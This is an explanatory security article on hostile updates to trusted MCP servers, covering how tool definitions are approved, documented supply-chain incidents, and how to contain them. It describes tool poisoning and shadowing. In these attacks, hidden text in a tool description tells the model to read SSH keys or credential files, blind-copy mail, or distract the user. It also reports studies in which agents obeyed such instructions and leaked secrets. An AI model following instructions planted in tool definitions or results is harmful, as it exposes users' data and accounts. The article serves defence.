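# Hostile updates to trusted MCP servers, and how to detect and contain them

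## What is an MCP server, and how does a user come to trust one?

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that AI applications use to find and call outside tools. A language model by itself only produces text, so another program has to send an email, query a database or open a file. The program that offers these tools is an MCP server, and MCP defines the format of the messages it exchanges with the AI application. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced the protocol in late 2024. Before that, according to *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Hou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), developers connected services to applications by hand, writing new authentication and error-handling code each time, or relied on plugin stores that worked with a single platform.

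Use of MCP has grown quickly. The post announcing the current revision of the standard (Model Context Protocol, 2026) reports nearly half a billion downloads a month of its main software development kits, the libraries developers use to build clients and servers. The TypeScript and Python kits have each passed one billion downloads in total. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), published the same day, reports more than 400 million downloads a month, a fourfold rise within the year. Neither monthly figure is a count of users, because automated build systems download the same library repeatedly. The release post also includes more direct evidence of use from one company, honeycomb.io, which sells software monitoring and reported that agents now make nearly 20% of its monthly interactive queries.

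The maintainers name each revision of the protocol by its date, and the current one, 2026-07-28, replaced 2025-11-25. It drops the opening handshake and the session that tied a client to a server, so each request now carries what the server needs to answer it. Older clients keep working for now because the new Model Context Protocol kit for TypeScript still answers 2025-format requests by default.

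### One request, from start to finish

The Model Context Protocol (2026) overview distinguishes between hosts, clients and servers. The host is the AI application, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. It creates a separate client to hold the connection to each server. In ordinary speech, "client" means the whole application, and the difference seldom matters.

Suppose a user has connected a server that handles company email. Before the model can use it, the client sends the server a request named `tools/list`. The server answers with a list of tool definitions, each a small structured record that describes one tool. A definition for sending mail might look like this:

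```json
{
  "name": "send_email",
  "title": "Send an email",
  "description": "Sends a message from the user's work account. Use it only when the user wants a message to go out.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "to": { "type": "string", "description": "Recipient's address" },
      "subject": { "type": "string" },
      "body": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["to", "body"]
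  },
  "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": false, "openWorldHint": true }
}
```

The client combines the tool definitions from all connected servers and gives them to the model along with the conversation. The user then asks the model to tell Priya that the meeting has moved to three o'clock. The model picks `send_email` and writes an address, a subject and a body as its arguments. The model only writes the call. The client intercepts it, may ask the user to confirm, and sends the tool's name and arguments to the server in a `tools/call` request. The server runs its own code and returns a result, usually a short text such as "Message sent", which the client adds to the conversation for the model to read. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) also allows the server to return a request for more information instead of a result, such as the user's account name on some service. The client then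 collects the answer and repeats the call.

The host keeps the full conversation history and gives a server only the context it needs, which Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes a design principle. The client sees only the arguments going in and the result coming out, and nothing in the exchange records what the server's code did in between. A server that sends Priya's message and secretly sends a copy to a stranger can return the same "Message sent" as one that sends only the original.

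### Which parts a person sees

The title in the definition above is for people, and a client can show it in menus and prompts. The name is an identifier that the model writes when it makes a call and the software uses to find the right tool, though people often see it too. The model relies mostly on the description and the input schema to decide whether to use the tool and what to put in each field.

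The annotations are for the software. A server uses `readOnlyHint`, for example, to indicate whether a tool changes anything, and a client may use it to decide whether to ask for confirmation. Clients must treat these hints as untrusted unless they trust the server, because a server can label a tool read-only and delete files anyway. About a year after annotations arrived in the March 2025 revision, the Model Context Protocol maintainers wrote that no client displayed them in its approval prompts. Some fields sent with the list, such as the one that sets how long a client may keep its copy, are also only for the software.

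The server's author writes each tool's description for the model to read, but the person who approves the tool typically sees a shortened version or none of it. Tool poisoning is the practice of hiding instructions to the model in a tool definition. The term comes from *MCP Security Notification* (2025) by the security company Invariant Labs, which built a tool that added two numbers and also took a third input named `sidenote`. After a plain first line, the tool's description told the model to read two files on the user's computer and pass their contents as the side note. One file held the settings and credentials of other MCP servers, and the other held the user's private SSH key (the secret that lets a person log in to other machines). The description also told the model to distract the user with an explanation of arithmetic.

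Invariant Labs tried this on Cursor, an AI code editor, and the agent sent both files. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but its dialog showed a simplified tool name and left out the full arguments even when expanded, so the key never appeared on screen. The function only returned the sum, but the theft was complete once the call reached the server. The test covered one client in April 2025, and Invariant Labs sells defences against such attacks, so it is weak evidence about how often today's models would obey. It is much better evidence that the structure lets whoever writes a tool's definition address the model in words the user probably won't read, and that has not changed.

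### Local servers and remote servers

A local server runs on the user's machine. The client starts it as a separate process and exchanges messages with it directly, without a network. Users get most local servers through the same channels as other software. A package is a bundle of code that a publisher offers under one name for others to install. A release is one numbered version of a package, such as 1.2.0. A registry stores packages and provides them on request; npm is the main one for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. A dependency is a package that another package needs to run, and the installer fetches it automatically. A lock file records the exact release of every package in an installation, including dependencies, so that a later installation can repeat it. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. Any change to the file changes the hash, so two parties can compare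 hashes to check that they hold the same file.

Many users never install an MCP server as a separate step. A launcher, such as npx for npm packages or uvx for Python ones, fetches the package and runs it. The Model Context Protocol guide to local servers uses the example of a server that reads and writes files. The user adds a few lines to the client's configuration file, which specify the command `npx -y @modelcontextprotocol/server-filesystem` followed by two folders. The `-y` switch makes npx install the package without asking for confirmation. The client then runs the command each time it starts.

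The command doesn't specify a version, so the launcher and the registry, rather than the user, determine which version of the code runs. SafeDep's *The State of MCP Registries* gives an example uvx configuration that also names a package, `mcp-server-fetch`, without a version.

The file server runs with the permissions of the user's account, and the maintainers warn in the guide that it can perform any file operation the user could perform by hand. The two folders in the command are arguments that the program reads when it starts, so they limit the server only as long as its code enforces that limit.

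The official MCP Registry, still in preview, lists servers but doesn't store their code. Each entry gives a server's name and description and points to a package on npm, PyPI or another registry, or to the address of a remote server. The Model Context Protocol maintainers check that a publisher controls the GitHub account or web domain in the server's name, but they leave code scanning to the package registries and to marketplaces that build on the list. A listing is therefore decent evidence of who published a server, but no evidence of what the server does. Model Context Protocol's *Moderation Policy* advises users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation".

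A remote server runs on its operator's computers, and the user's client reaches it over the network. Sentry, a service that tracks software errors, runs one on its own platform. One remote server typically serves many clients, and users don't have to install it on each device. When the operator fixes a bug, every user gets the fix at once.

The user of a remote server never has its code, so there is no package to read, no file to hash and no old version to go back to. Users can examine the tool definitions and the results of calls, but they have to trust the operator about the rest. Even the definitions may differ between users, because the specification allows a server to vary its tool list according to the credentials a request carries. This is useful for hiding write tools from users with read-only access, but it also means that a reviewer with a test account can't assume that colleagues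 will receive the same list.

### What the approval covers

With a local server, the user approves a command. Some clients offer one-click installation, where a link fills in the configuration, and the standard did not at first require them to show the user the command. Delimarsky (2025) proposed a remedy in *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation*, which is now part of the standard. Before running anything, a client that offers one-click installation must display the exact command with all its arguments, warn that it may be dangerous, and wait for the user to agree. This addresses commands that are visibly malicious, but the dialog usually contains `npx -y` and a package name, so the user learns nothing about the code inside the package. Delimarsky concedes that people may approve malicious commands despite the warning, and the requirement applies only to new installations.

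To connect a remote server, the user approves an address and a set of permissions. In Anthropic's instructions for Claude, the user enters the server's URL, signs in to the service, and reviews the scopes, which are the specific permissions the server requests. On a company plan, an Owner adds the server for the whole organisation. It then appears in every member's list, and each member connects with a personal account. The Owner therefore makes much of the trust decision for everyone, but each member's permissions are separate. Users can later restrict a server by blocking individual tools, and GitHub's server has a read-only mode.

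Users may also be asked to approve individual tool calls. The MCP specification requires applications to get the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool, but its maintainers note that the protocol cannot enforce this. How much protection approval gives therefore depends on the client and on the user's patience. Claude, for example, has an "Always allow" setting, which Anthropic advises users to reserve for trusted servers. According to the MCP maintainers, developers of autonomous agents see confirmations as friction and rely more on sandboxing (running code in a confined environment), while most clients trust a server because someone installed it, so much depends in practice on the initial decision to install.

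### The problem

That first decision to trust a server applies to a package name, a command or a web address, which can stay the same while the code and definitions behind it change. If a package's publisher releases a new version, a configuration that doesn't specify a version may load it the next time the client starts. The operator of a remote server can replace its code at any time without the user seeing any change.

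The protocol lets a server's tool list change over time, which is reasonable because servers gain features and fix faults like any other software. Clients can subscribe to notices of changes, but the subscription is optional and the Model Context Protocol maintainers do not guarantee that every notice will arrive. When one does, the application in their walk-through fetches the new list and immediately updates the tools the model can use. The walk-through has no step for asking the user again. Individual clients can add one. Where they don't, a poisoned description "goes live with no extra review", as The Hacker News (2026) put it in a report on an attack scenario from Microsoft.

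A hostile update, known in the industry as a "rug pull", is any change after approval that makes a server act against its users. The user approves a server once, based on what they can see at the time, but the server can change at any point afterward. The new version inherits whatever permissions the user granted the old one, so it can do harm without further approval. Anthropic advises people who connect Claude to a remote server to watch for unexpected changes in how the server's tools behave. This is sound advice, but it leaves detection to the person least able to see inside the server.

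## How does a server that passed review become hostile?

Invariant Labs described the hostile update in April 2025, in the same notice that introduced tool poisoning. It called the attack a "rug pull", a cryptocurrency term for promoters taking investors' money and vanishing. In the company's account, a malicious server rewrites a tool's description after the client has approved the tool, adding instructions for the model. Invariant Labs noted that similar attacks already happened on PyPI, where people uploaded packages and later modified them to include harmful code.

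The name caught on within the month. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, passed on another author's description of the attack, in which the user approves a safe-looking tool on day one and by day seven it is sending the user's API keys to an attacker. By March 2026, *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) had listed it as one of 38 threats to MCP systems and defined it as any change in behaviour after the initial audit. This wider definition is more useful because attackers in the known incidents have mostly changed the code and left the description alone.

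A server that passed review can become hostile in six ways. The owner can change the code. An attacker can get into the publisher's account or build system. A library that the server depends on can turn hostile. The operator of a remote server can change what runs there without releasing anything. Someone can rewrite only the tool definition. Hostile code that was in the server all along can start to run. Some of these would be much easier for the user to notice than others.

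### The owner changes the code

Postmark, a service companies use to send email, kept the code of an MCP server named postmark-mcp on GitHub. On 15 September 2025, a developer with the account name phanpak published a package of the same name on npm. Koi, the security company that exposed the package, found that the developer had copied Postmark's code. Postmark was not involved, and said in a statement reported by The Hacker News that the npm package was never official.

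Koi counted fifteen clean versions of the postmark-mcp package. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, added one line that blind-copied outgoing mail to an address at giftshop.club. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* compared version 1.0.15 with 1.0.18, the last release it noted, and found no other notable difference. In the 1.0.18 code that Snyk reproduced, the line appears in the tool that sends ordinary messages but not in the one that fills in a template, so Koi's statement that the package copied every email is slightly overstated, at least for that version.

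A user could have seen the version number go up, but the package name, the npm account, the command in the client's configuration and the tool definition all stayed the same. After each message, the tool still returned "Email sent successfully!" and the recipient the user had chosen. Someone who read version 1.0.15 line by line would have correctly approved it, but that approval did not cover later versions.

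Snyk's timeline puts version 1.0.0 on 15 September and version 1.0.18 on 17 September, so the fifteen clean versions came out within about two days. This doesn't support Koi's account of a tool that earned trust over months. The case is good evidence that a hostile release can follow a clean one, but we can learn little from it about servers with a long record. It also shows that the number of releases is a poor sign of maturity.

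Koi speculates that the developer acted because of money trouble, a bribe or a whim, but concedes that nobody can tell. It found a software engineer in Paris who used a real name, had a profile full of legitimate projects, and didn't answer when Koi asked for an explanation. Two days is short enough that the clean versions may have been preparation for the attack. But the stolen mail went to giftshop.club, which looked to Koi like another of the developer's side projects, and that would be a careless choice in a planned attack.

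The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads in total, while Koi reports about 1,500 a week. The figures are compatible because the package was on npm for at most ten days, but neither is the number of users. Koi guessed that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen each day. It assumed that a fifth of the weekly downloads were in active use, that these represented 300 organisations, and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day.

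The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi made contact, and Snyk found it gone by 25 September. The deletion didn't affect installed copies, which would have gone on copying mail until their users removed them.

A package can also acquire a new owner while keeping its name. The original developer of mcp-search-server removed it from PyPI, and someone else then registered the name. Hacktron's *mcp-search-server @2.0.1* (2026) reproduces the entry from OSV, a public database of vulnerable and malicious packages. According to that entry, the new owner's versions of July 2026 first advertised an optional feature for pooling computing power, supposedly for faster results. The new owner later built the feature into the code, which then contacted an outside address on every run without asking. The feature did nothing else, but another package that the same user published at the same time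 mined cryptocurrency on its users' machines. A configuration that asks for mcp-search-server without a version would get the new owner's code at the next fresh installation. A person could see on PyPI that the account had changed, but nothing in the configuration would prompt them to check.

### An attacker takes the account or the build pipeline

An attacker who can publish under the owner's name can make a server hostile without the owner's cooperation. Many projects automate their releases. They keep their source code in a GitHub repository, where a service called GitHub Actions runs a script, known as a workflow, that builds the package and sends it to the registry.

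Since July 2025, npm has let projects name one workflow as their trusted publisher. GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) explains that the registry then accepts releases from that workflow using a short-lived credential, so there is no long-lived password to steal. The system also attaches a provenance attestation by default, a signed record of which source and build process produced the package. But trusted publishing also means that anyone who can change the repository may be able to publish.

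On 9 September 2026, an intruder used the maintainer's account to publish malicious releases of @dforge-core/dforge-mcp, an MCP server on npm, according to an investigation by the security company CloudSEK reported in Infosecurity Magazine. The intruder used the account for 105 minutes. The account could already push changes to the main branch, the project's official line of code. The intruder changed three lines so that any push to that branch would start the release workflow, and 14 minutes later rewrote the workflow so that it could publish without anyone's involvement. The first malicious release, 0.2.20, failed and broke installation of the package. The next one, 0.2.21, worked and remained the latest version for 35 minutes and 38 seconds.

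Release 0.2.21 contained a loader, a small piece of code that fetches and starts other code, on one line of a 99-kilobyte file. The loader set off a four-stage chain that ended in a remote shell, which let the attacker run commands on the victim's machine and deleted itself from the disk as it ran. The loader ran only when the MCP server started, so anyone who installed 0.2.21 but never launched it was safe. This can't have protected many people, since clients normally launch their local servers whenever they open.

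The release also carried valid provenance, because the project's real workflow had built it from a commit the attacker had made. Users saw the usual package name, publisher and workflow, and only the version number changed. Anyone watching the repository could have seen the edits to the workflow, and anyone who tried to install 0.2.20 would have hit an error, but an error in a new release looks like an ordinary mistake.

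CloudSEK could not establish how the intruder got in. It suspects that a malicious extension or package had infected a developer's machine, and it links the loader to PolinRider, a credential-stealing campaign that other researchers attribute to North Korea. CloudSEK's one independent check did not confirm that attribution. CloudSEK found no flaw in GitHub or npm and described each step as "an authorised action taken with a stolen key". It also found no evidence that the attackers had compromised any organisation. This is only mildly reassuring, because the maintainer, OSV and GitHub's database had not issued warnings when CloudSEK published its report on 20 September, so people who had run the release had little reason to check for a compromise.

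The method was a couple of months old by then. In July 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Compromised AsyncAPI npm Packages Deliver Multi-Stage Botnet Malware* (2026), an attacker with push access to the AsyncAPI project used the project's own workflows to publish five malicious versions, again with valid provenance. There too the code ran when a program loaded the package, whereas earlier attacks of the same family had relied on installation scripts.

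An attack on the developers of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, left even less for a reviewer to find. Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud* describes how in May 2026 the attacker submitted a proposed change from a separate copy of the repository. A misconfigured workflow ran on the proposal and let the attacker write to the project's build cache, a store of files that later builds reuse. Eight hours later, a maintainer merged an ordinary change. The release workflow then loaded the poisoned cache and ran the attacker's code, which took credentials from the build machine's memory and used them to publish. A reviewer reading the source on the main branch would probably have found nothing wrong, because the hostile code came in through the cache.

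Sometimes an attacker publishes a release without using the project's build pipeline, which may leave visible signs in the release. On 23 September 2026, *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack* (Zanki, 2026) reported malicious releases of two packages from MemOS, which gives AI agents a memory. One was a Python library and the other a plugin for the agent program OpenClaw. Neither is an MCP server, but the plugin has a similar place among an agent's tools. SC Media lists the affected versions as 0.1.21, 0.1.23 and 0.1.25 of the plugin and 2.0.34 of the library. The plugin's malware ran when OpenClaw's gateway started, and again each time the agent consulted its memory after a user's prompt. The account that published these releases had published legitimate ones before, but these lacked the field in which npm records the source commit. They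 had not come through the project's normal build, so researchers at Socket, the security company that found them, suspected that the account had been stolen.

Attackers were still using stolen accounts in November 2026. Socket's *Malicious bee-js npm Release and Swarm Desktop Releases Deliver SleepyDuck* (2026) describes how someone used a compromised maintainer account to publish a malicious version of bee-js, an npm package that is also not an MCP server.

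### The June 2026 worm and its MCP-themed packages

In June 2026, a worm (malware that spreads itself) nicknamed Hades reached PyPI. It stole credentials, including those developers use to publish packages, from the machines it infected and tried to use them to infect more packages. Endor Labs' *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens* reports six malicious releases in under 60 seconds on 8 June, which Endor Labs quarantined within half an hour.

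The next batch included five packages with MCP in their names, and Corgea (2026) lists the bad versions of each. Most of them seem to have been decoys rather than trusted MCP servers that turned hostile. SC Media's *Mini Shai-Hulud ‘Hades’ variant affects 23 PyPI package versions* reports that the attackers created langchain-core-mcp and other MCP-themed packages as lookalikes, while the bioinformatics packages were genuine projects that the worm infected.

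OSV's entry for langchain-core-mcp, *MAL-2026-5318* (2026), includes a report from Amazon's scanner of an impersonation of the well-known library langchain-core, and a report from another contributor of two compromised versions. Impersonation is more likely, since the package had copied the real library's description word for word.

The clearest exception is ray-mcp-server, a working MCP server for Ray, a system that spreads computing jobs over many machines. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1074* (2026), attackers used stolen credentials to publish malicious releases of it on 8 June. Socket's *ray-mcp-server* page lists two versions, marks 0.2.1 as malicious, and shows 24 downloads a week. So the worm produced at least one hostile update to a real MCP server, but few people can have received it.

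### A dependency turns hostile

A server can also become hostile through a change in its dependencies, without any action by its publisher. Each package has a manifest that lists the other packages it needs, usually with a range of acceptable versions. The postmark-mcp manifest, which Snyk also reproduced, lists five libraries, each with a caret before its version number. Postmark's own library, for example, is listed as ^4.0.5, which lets the installer take any later release below 5.0.0. These libraries have their own dependencies, usually with ranges too, so two people who install the same version of a server a month apart can end up running different code.

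When one of those libraries turns hostile, the server keeps the same name, version number, publisher, source and package hash. The change is in the folder of installed libraries, which few users ever open. The hostile code still runs inside the server's process with the server's permissions.

The warning signs, when there are any, appear one or more steps down the dependency chain. In May 2026 three malicious versions of node-ipc appeared on npm. The Hacker News' *Stealer Backdoor Found in 3 Node-IPC Versions Targeting Developer Secrets* (2026) reports that the account that published them was on the package's maintainer list but had never published it before, and that the package had gone 21 months without a release. Either an attacker had taken over the account or someone had added it for the purpose. Anyone who looked at node-ipc's page would have noticed the new publisher and the long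 gap, but a user of a server built on node-ipc has little reason to know that the package exists.

TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* reports that a worm reached more than 1,300 packages in August 2026, after attackers compromised GitHub accounts linked to popular libraries such as Keyv and Cacheable. These reports cover npm libraries in general and don't show how many MCP servers loaded a bad version, but MCP servers have no special protection against bad versions.

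### A remote operator changes the code

The operator of a remote server can replace its code for every user without publishing a release, and nothing on the user's side detects the change. The address stays the same, and users have little else to identify the server by because, as Shen and colleagues point out, MCP requires no cryptographic proof of who runs a server or what it contains.

Whoever writes a server's code chooses the version number it reports to clients. The source code of postmark-mcp release 1.0.18, for example, sets that number to 1.0.0.

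Remote servers can turn hostile for the same reasons packages do. The operator may decide to abuse users' trust, an intruder may take over the hosting account, or a rebuild may pull in a compromised library. Someone who buys the business or its web domain also acquires the users' connections. Hostile changes to a remote server are harder to detect, however. Koi discovered the change in postmark-mcp because its scanner could examine version 1.0.16 and flag the new behaviour. If the developer had offered the same server remotely, Koi could not have inspected the added line, and the only trace would have been in the mail itself. Most documented incidents involve packages, but because changes to remote servers are harder to detect, this is poor evidence that remote servers turn hostile less often.

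### Only the tool definition changes

Invariant Labs first described this case. The server's code does what it did before, and only the text that the model reads changes. The description of a harmless search tool could gain hidden instructions like those in the company's adding tool, and the search would still return genuine results.

One edit can change the tool definitions on a remote server. A local server's new definitions would normally arrive in a new release, but MCP doesn't require a program to keep its tool definitions in its package. The program could fetch them from a website each time it starts, so the definitions could change while the package's version number and hash stayed the same.

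This route is the easiest for software to detect, because the client receives the full altered text and could compare it with the old version. A person may notice nothing, since the tool's name and title can stay the same.

There is less evidence of attackers poisoning a trusted server's tool definitions than of them changing its code. Shen and colleagues listed only threats that someone had carried out successfully, in a laboratory or in real use, so this attack's inclusion shows that it is feasible but not how common it is. Attackers have used poisoned definitions in the wild. *Malicious npm Packages Harvest Crypto Keys, CI Secrets, and API Tokens* (The Hacker News, February 2026) described a campaign whose malware wrote a rogue MCP server into the configuration of Claude Desktop, Cursor and several other clients. The server offered three harmless-looking tools, each with hidden instructions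 in its definition to collect the user's keys and passwords. But the malware installed a new server, so this was tool poisoning without a hostile update. An attacker who already controls a trusted server could add the same instructions to its tool definitions with less effort.

### Dormant code wakes

In the last case, the reviewer approved the same release that later does the harm, so its version, hash, publisher and tool definition stay the same. The harm starts when a condition that was absent during the reviewer's test is met.

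Time is the simplest condition. The malware in the February campaign had two parts. The first stole some credentials immediately, and the second waited 48 hours plus a random delay of up to 48 more. A reviewer who installed one of those packages and watched it for a day would have missed the second part, which did most of the damage. The delay differed by machine, so two users who installed the package together would have seen the second part start at different times. The campaign also included four packages with no malicious code, which the researchers called sleepers. These could have done harm only through a new release, which would at least have changed the version number.

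The condition can also be where the code is running. Version 12.0.1 of node-ipc computed a hash from the file path of the program that had loaded it and compared the result with one stored in the code. If the two didn't match, it did nothing, so it was inert on every machine but the target's, including a reviewer's. A researcher at the security company StepSecurity concluded that the attacker had a particular project or developer in mind and had worked out the hash beforehand. The two malicious 9.x versions had no such check and ran everywhere. The AsyncAPI malware avoided machines that looked like test environments or had certain security products installed.

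The newest variant stays hidden until Python dependencies unlock it, as The Hacker News reported in December 2026 in *8 Malicious PyPI Packages Use Python Dependencies as Keys* (2026). The package langchain-core-mcp may have worked similarly. According to SC Media's account of Socket's analysis, it contained a loader that searched the machine for a malicious file the package didn't include, so a second package could have supplied the file later. OSV's entry describes a file of that kind inside version 1.4.3, so the package's contents may have differed between releases.

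None of these is a documented case of a long-trusted MCP server with a time bomb in it. But an MCP server is an ordinary program, so all of these tricks would work in one without modification.

A loader also lets the attacker change the attack after publishing the release. The dforge-mcp package contained only the first stage, and the attacker's infrastructure supplied the rest. CloudSEK found that every stage still responded five days after the bad release was removed from npm, so a machine that still launched version 0.2.21 could have received whatever the attacker was serving that day.

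## What can a hostile server reach?

A server's reach is everything it can read, change or send with the permissions it holds. Reach limits the harm a hostile update can do. A server's reach depends on where it runs, what the client sends it, and how easily its text can steer the model into using other servers' tools.

### Files, keys and connections on the user's machine

Because a local server runs with the user's permissions, it can usually read documents, source code, SSH keys and the login tokens that other programs keep in the home folder. It can also connect to any address the machine can reach, including internal company systems that outsiders can't contact.

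A hostile server can also read whatever the client gives it at launch. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) reproduces code from NextChat, an open-source chat application, that starts each server with a command, its arguments and a set of environment variables. Environment variables are named settings that a program receives when it starts, and users commonly put the server's API key in one of them.

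The client's configuration file may be the most damaging thing a hostile server can reach. In the Invariant Labs demonstration, a poisoned tool description led the model to read a file that held the credentials of other MCP servers. A hostile local server can also open that file directly with its own code. One bad update can therefore expose the accounts behind every server whose keys are stored there.

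Honest servers use much of this access too, which makes misuse hard to spot. An indexing tool has to read files, and some servers have to start helper programs. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (2025) sorts what servers' code accesses into files, memory, network and system resources.

### What a remote server receives

A remote server receives any access token the user has granted it and the arguments of each call, which may contain the full text of an email or a block of private code. It can't open files on the user's machine directly.

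*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) reports that, of 7,973 live servers, about 41% had no authentication, 29% relied on fixed tokens or API keys, and 30% used OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an account without handing over the password. Servers without authentication put the operator's own data at risk, and one in the study gave access to a customer-records system. A hostile update is more worrying on an OAuth server, because OAuth is the usual way to link a remote server to a user's accounts on other services.

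Some secrets will reach a hostile server even if it never attacks. *MCPHunt* (2026) tested five models on 147 tasks that involved several servers. The tasks required agents to read from one system and write to another, and in doing so the agents copied credentials along with the rest of the data.

### Through the model to other servers

The model reads the text of all connected servers together, so any one of them can affect how it uses the others. *MCPXKIT* (Guo, Liu et al., 2025) describes a "shadowing" attack in which one tool's description changes how the model calls another, legitimate tool, even if the user never runs the first. For example, a calculator's description could include an instruction to add a blind copy to every message the model sends with a legitimate email tool. The email server would then receive a well-formed request carrying the user's authority.

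A server's results can also lead the agent to misuse other servers. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) analyses a case from Snyk's research team with two servers, one that fetches web pages and one that converts files to text. Hidden instructions in a web page led the agent to read a local file with the second server and send its contents out with the first. Each step looked valid by itself. A hostile server could return the same instructions in its own results, so confining it tightly doesn't help much if another server the agent uses can read the whole disk.

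Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, measured this path in July 2026. They connected each agent to an honest server that had tools for handling files and sending web requests, and to a hostile server whose tool definitions contained instructions to the model. They planted a secret in a shared folder and monitored a web server that stood in for the attacker's. The user's request was always harmless. They ran 45 attack scenarios on 18 models through 12 set-ups, of which 11 used agent frameworks (libraries for building agents) and one used none.

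The attack succeeded in 22.9% of the 9,215 runs that produced a verdict, but about half of the successes were calls to the hostile server's own tools, so this figure overstates how often one server used another's tools. The best evidence of such cross-server use is the 742 runs (about 8%) in which a request arrived at the attacker's address, since only the honest server's tools could send one. In 255 of those runs, a little under 3% of the total, the request contained the secret.

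How often the attack succeeded depended mostly on the model. It succeeded in 0.4% of runs with Claude Fable 5, 1.5% with Claude Opus 4.8, 12.4% with GPT-5.5 and 49.7% with Amazon's Nova Pro. Nine of the twelve set-ups had overall rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. The framework Pydantic AI had a lower rate, 16.6%, because it does not load two tools with the same name, which blocked 14 of the scenarios. No framework inspected the tool descriptions.

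The low rates for the best models are encouraging, but the scenarios came from published techniques, and Shaikh and Montaruli acknowledge that a model may have seen similar attacks in training. *A2M* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks refined by trial and error. A program rewrote a tool's name and description until the agent chose it, then used records of failed attempts to improve the text the tool returned. Against GLM-4.6, the model used for this refinement, the attacks succeeded 74.4% of the time on average across three aims (stealing data, tampering with the user's files or settings, and derailing the task). The same tools averaged 24.5% on four other models. GPT-5 called the malicious tool in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of tasks but never leaked data.

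Neither experiment tested a server that became hostile after a period of normal behavior. *TrustShiftProbe* (Rostamzadeh, Narula et al., 2026) did, using servers that returned correct results for a number of calls and then corrupted ones, with their tool definitions unchanged. Across six models, the agent accepted the false result in most cases, and the average success rate for all nine kinds of attack was 69.5%. Attempts to obtain secrets outside the server's task all at once succeeded only 5% to 11% of the time. When the server tried to gather secrets in small pieces over many calls, the success rate ranged from 0% for GPT-5 to 55% for Claude Opus 4.8, though the samples were small.

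So a hostile update can probably mislead a user more easily than it can take over the other tools. The danger of a takeover is greatest with weaker models and when attackers have tested their attack on the model the victim uses.

### Why an update needs no new permission

None of this access depends on the version of the code. The operating system gives a program the rights of the account that starts it, so a new release launched from the same configuration gets the same rights as the old one. A client that holds a token for a web address sends the token with its next request to that address, even if the code running there has changed.

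The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's coding agent, divides the safety of connecting a server into five questions: where the client found the server's configuration, whether the server may load in this session, which account it uses, which tools the model may call, and whether each call had the intended effect. Users answer the first four by names and accounts, which a hostile update can leave unchanged. Only checking the effects of calls would reveal such an update, and someone has to keep doing so.

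The user would see a new request only if the update needed something outside the existing grant, such as a wider token scope. An attacker can avoid triggering a request by misusing permissions the server already has, as happened with postmark-mcp's permission to send mail.

### Why people seldom watch the calls

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, traced the code of 41 popular open-source clients and agent-building kits. By default, 32 of them run ordinary tool calls without an approval step, including all 16 kits and 16 of the 25 finished applications. They then paired the applications with 269 destructive tools, meaning tools that can irreversibly delete data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. In 60.7% of pairs, nothing required a person's approval. Adding seven closed-source applications, including Claude Desktop and Cursor, lowers the figure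 to 47.5%. Each application counts equally regardless of how many people use it, so these percentages are not shares of real calls.

Yao and colleagues assumed an honest server, and the risk is greater if the server is hostile. Some servers ask the user to confirm a dangerous action, but a hostile update can remove that step. Some clients also let the server influence their own prompts. VS Code skips the prompt for tools marked read-only, and OpenAI's Codex CLI uses tool annotations to decide whether to prompt, so an update could avoid a prompt by relabelling a tool.

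Majeed and colleagues studied 1,723 applications on GitHub and found that 37.2% could block a tool call until a person approved it, and 90.8% logged at least part of the process. A log helps investigators afterwards but doesn't stop the call. NextChat, for example, writes a line to its log and runs the request.

Yao and colleagues calculate that if clients prompted for every tool not marked safe, the unapproved share would drop to 5.4%. But among harmless tools that the researchers' software had wrongly flagged, the share that triggers a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. Users who see that many prompts are likely to stop reading them.

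### Shrinking the reach

A server's unused permissions do no harm until an update starts using them. Tools for finding unneeded permissions in MCP servers are starting to appear. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) presents one that searches a Python server's code for risky operations and also runs the server in a sandbox to see what it does. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) describes another, which uses an MCP tool's description and configuration to infer which files the tool should need, then tests with fake credentials whether it will return others.

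These tools show what a server can do, but not how much unneeded access servers typically have. Firmer numbers exist for serverless applications, which run on a cloud provider's machines with an explicit list of permissions. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) examined 789 of them and found that 47.7% had more permissions than they needed. The median application had nine permissions and needed one. Most local MCP servers have no such list and run with the user's full account access, so their unneeded access is probably greater.

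Several measures cut the excess:

- **Narrow token scopes** limit what a server can do in an online account, for example by letting it read a calendar but not change it. Choosing them is harder than it sounds. Of 23,603 Google API operations that require a scope, 46% accept more than one, and *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) counts up to 73 alternatives for a single operation.
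- **Containers** give a local server its own file system, in which it sees only the folders the user maps into it. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) ran ten real servers this way, including ones for email, Notion and local files, so confinement needn't break ordinary servers.
- **Read-only file access** lets a server read a folder without altering it. It doesn't stop the server from sending the contents elsewhere.
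- **A list of allowed network destinations** blocks connections to any other address. It works best for servers that need only one or two services, and poorly for a web browser.
- **A separate account for each server** limits the data that one server can touch. It also lets the user cut off that server alone, and shows in the service's logs which server did what.

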